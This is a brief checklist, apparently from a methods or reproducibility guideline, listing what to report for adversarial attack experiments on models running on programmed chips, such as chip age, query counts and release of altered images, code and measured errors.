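- The chip's age since programming, and when the tester re-measured it
- Queries, chip time and internal measurements for each attack
- The altered images, code, weights and measured chip errors, or the reason for withholding them
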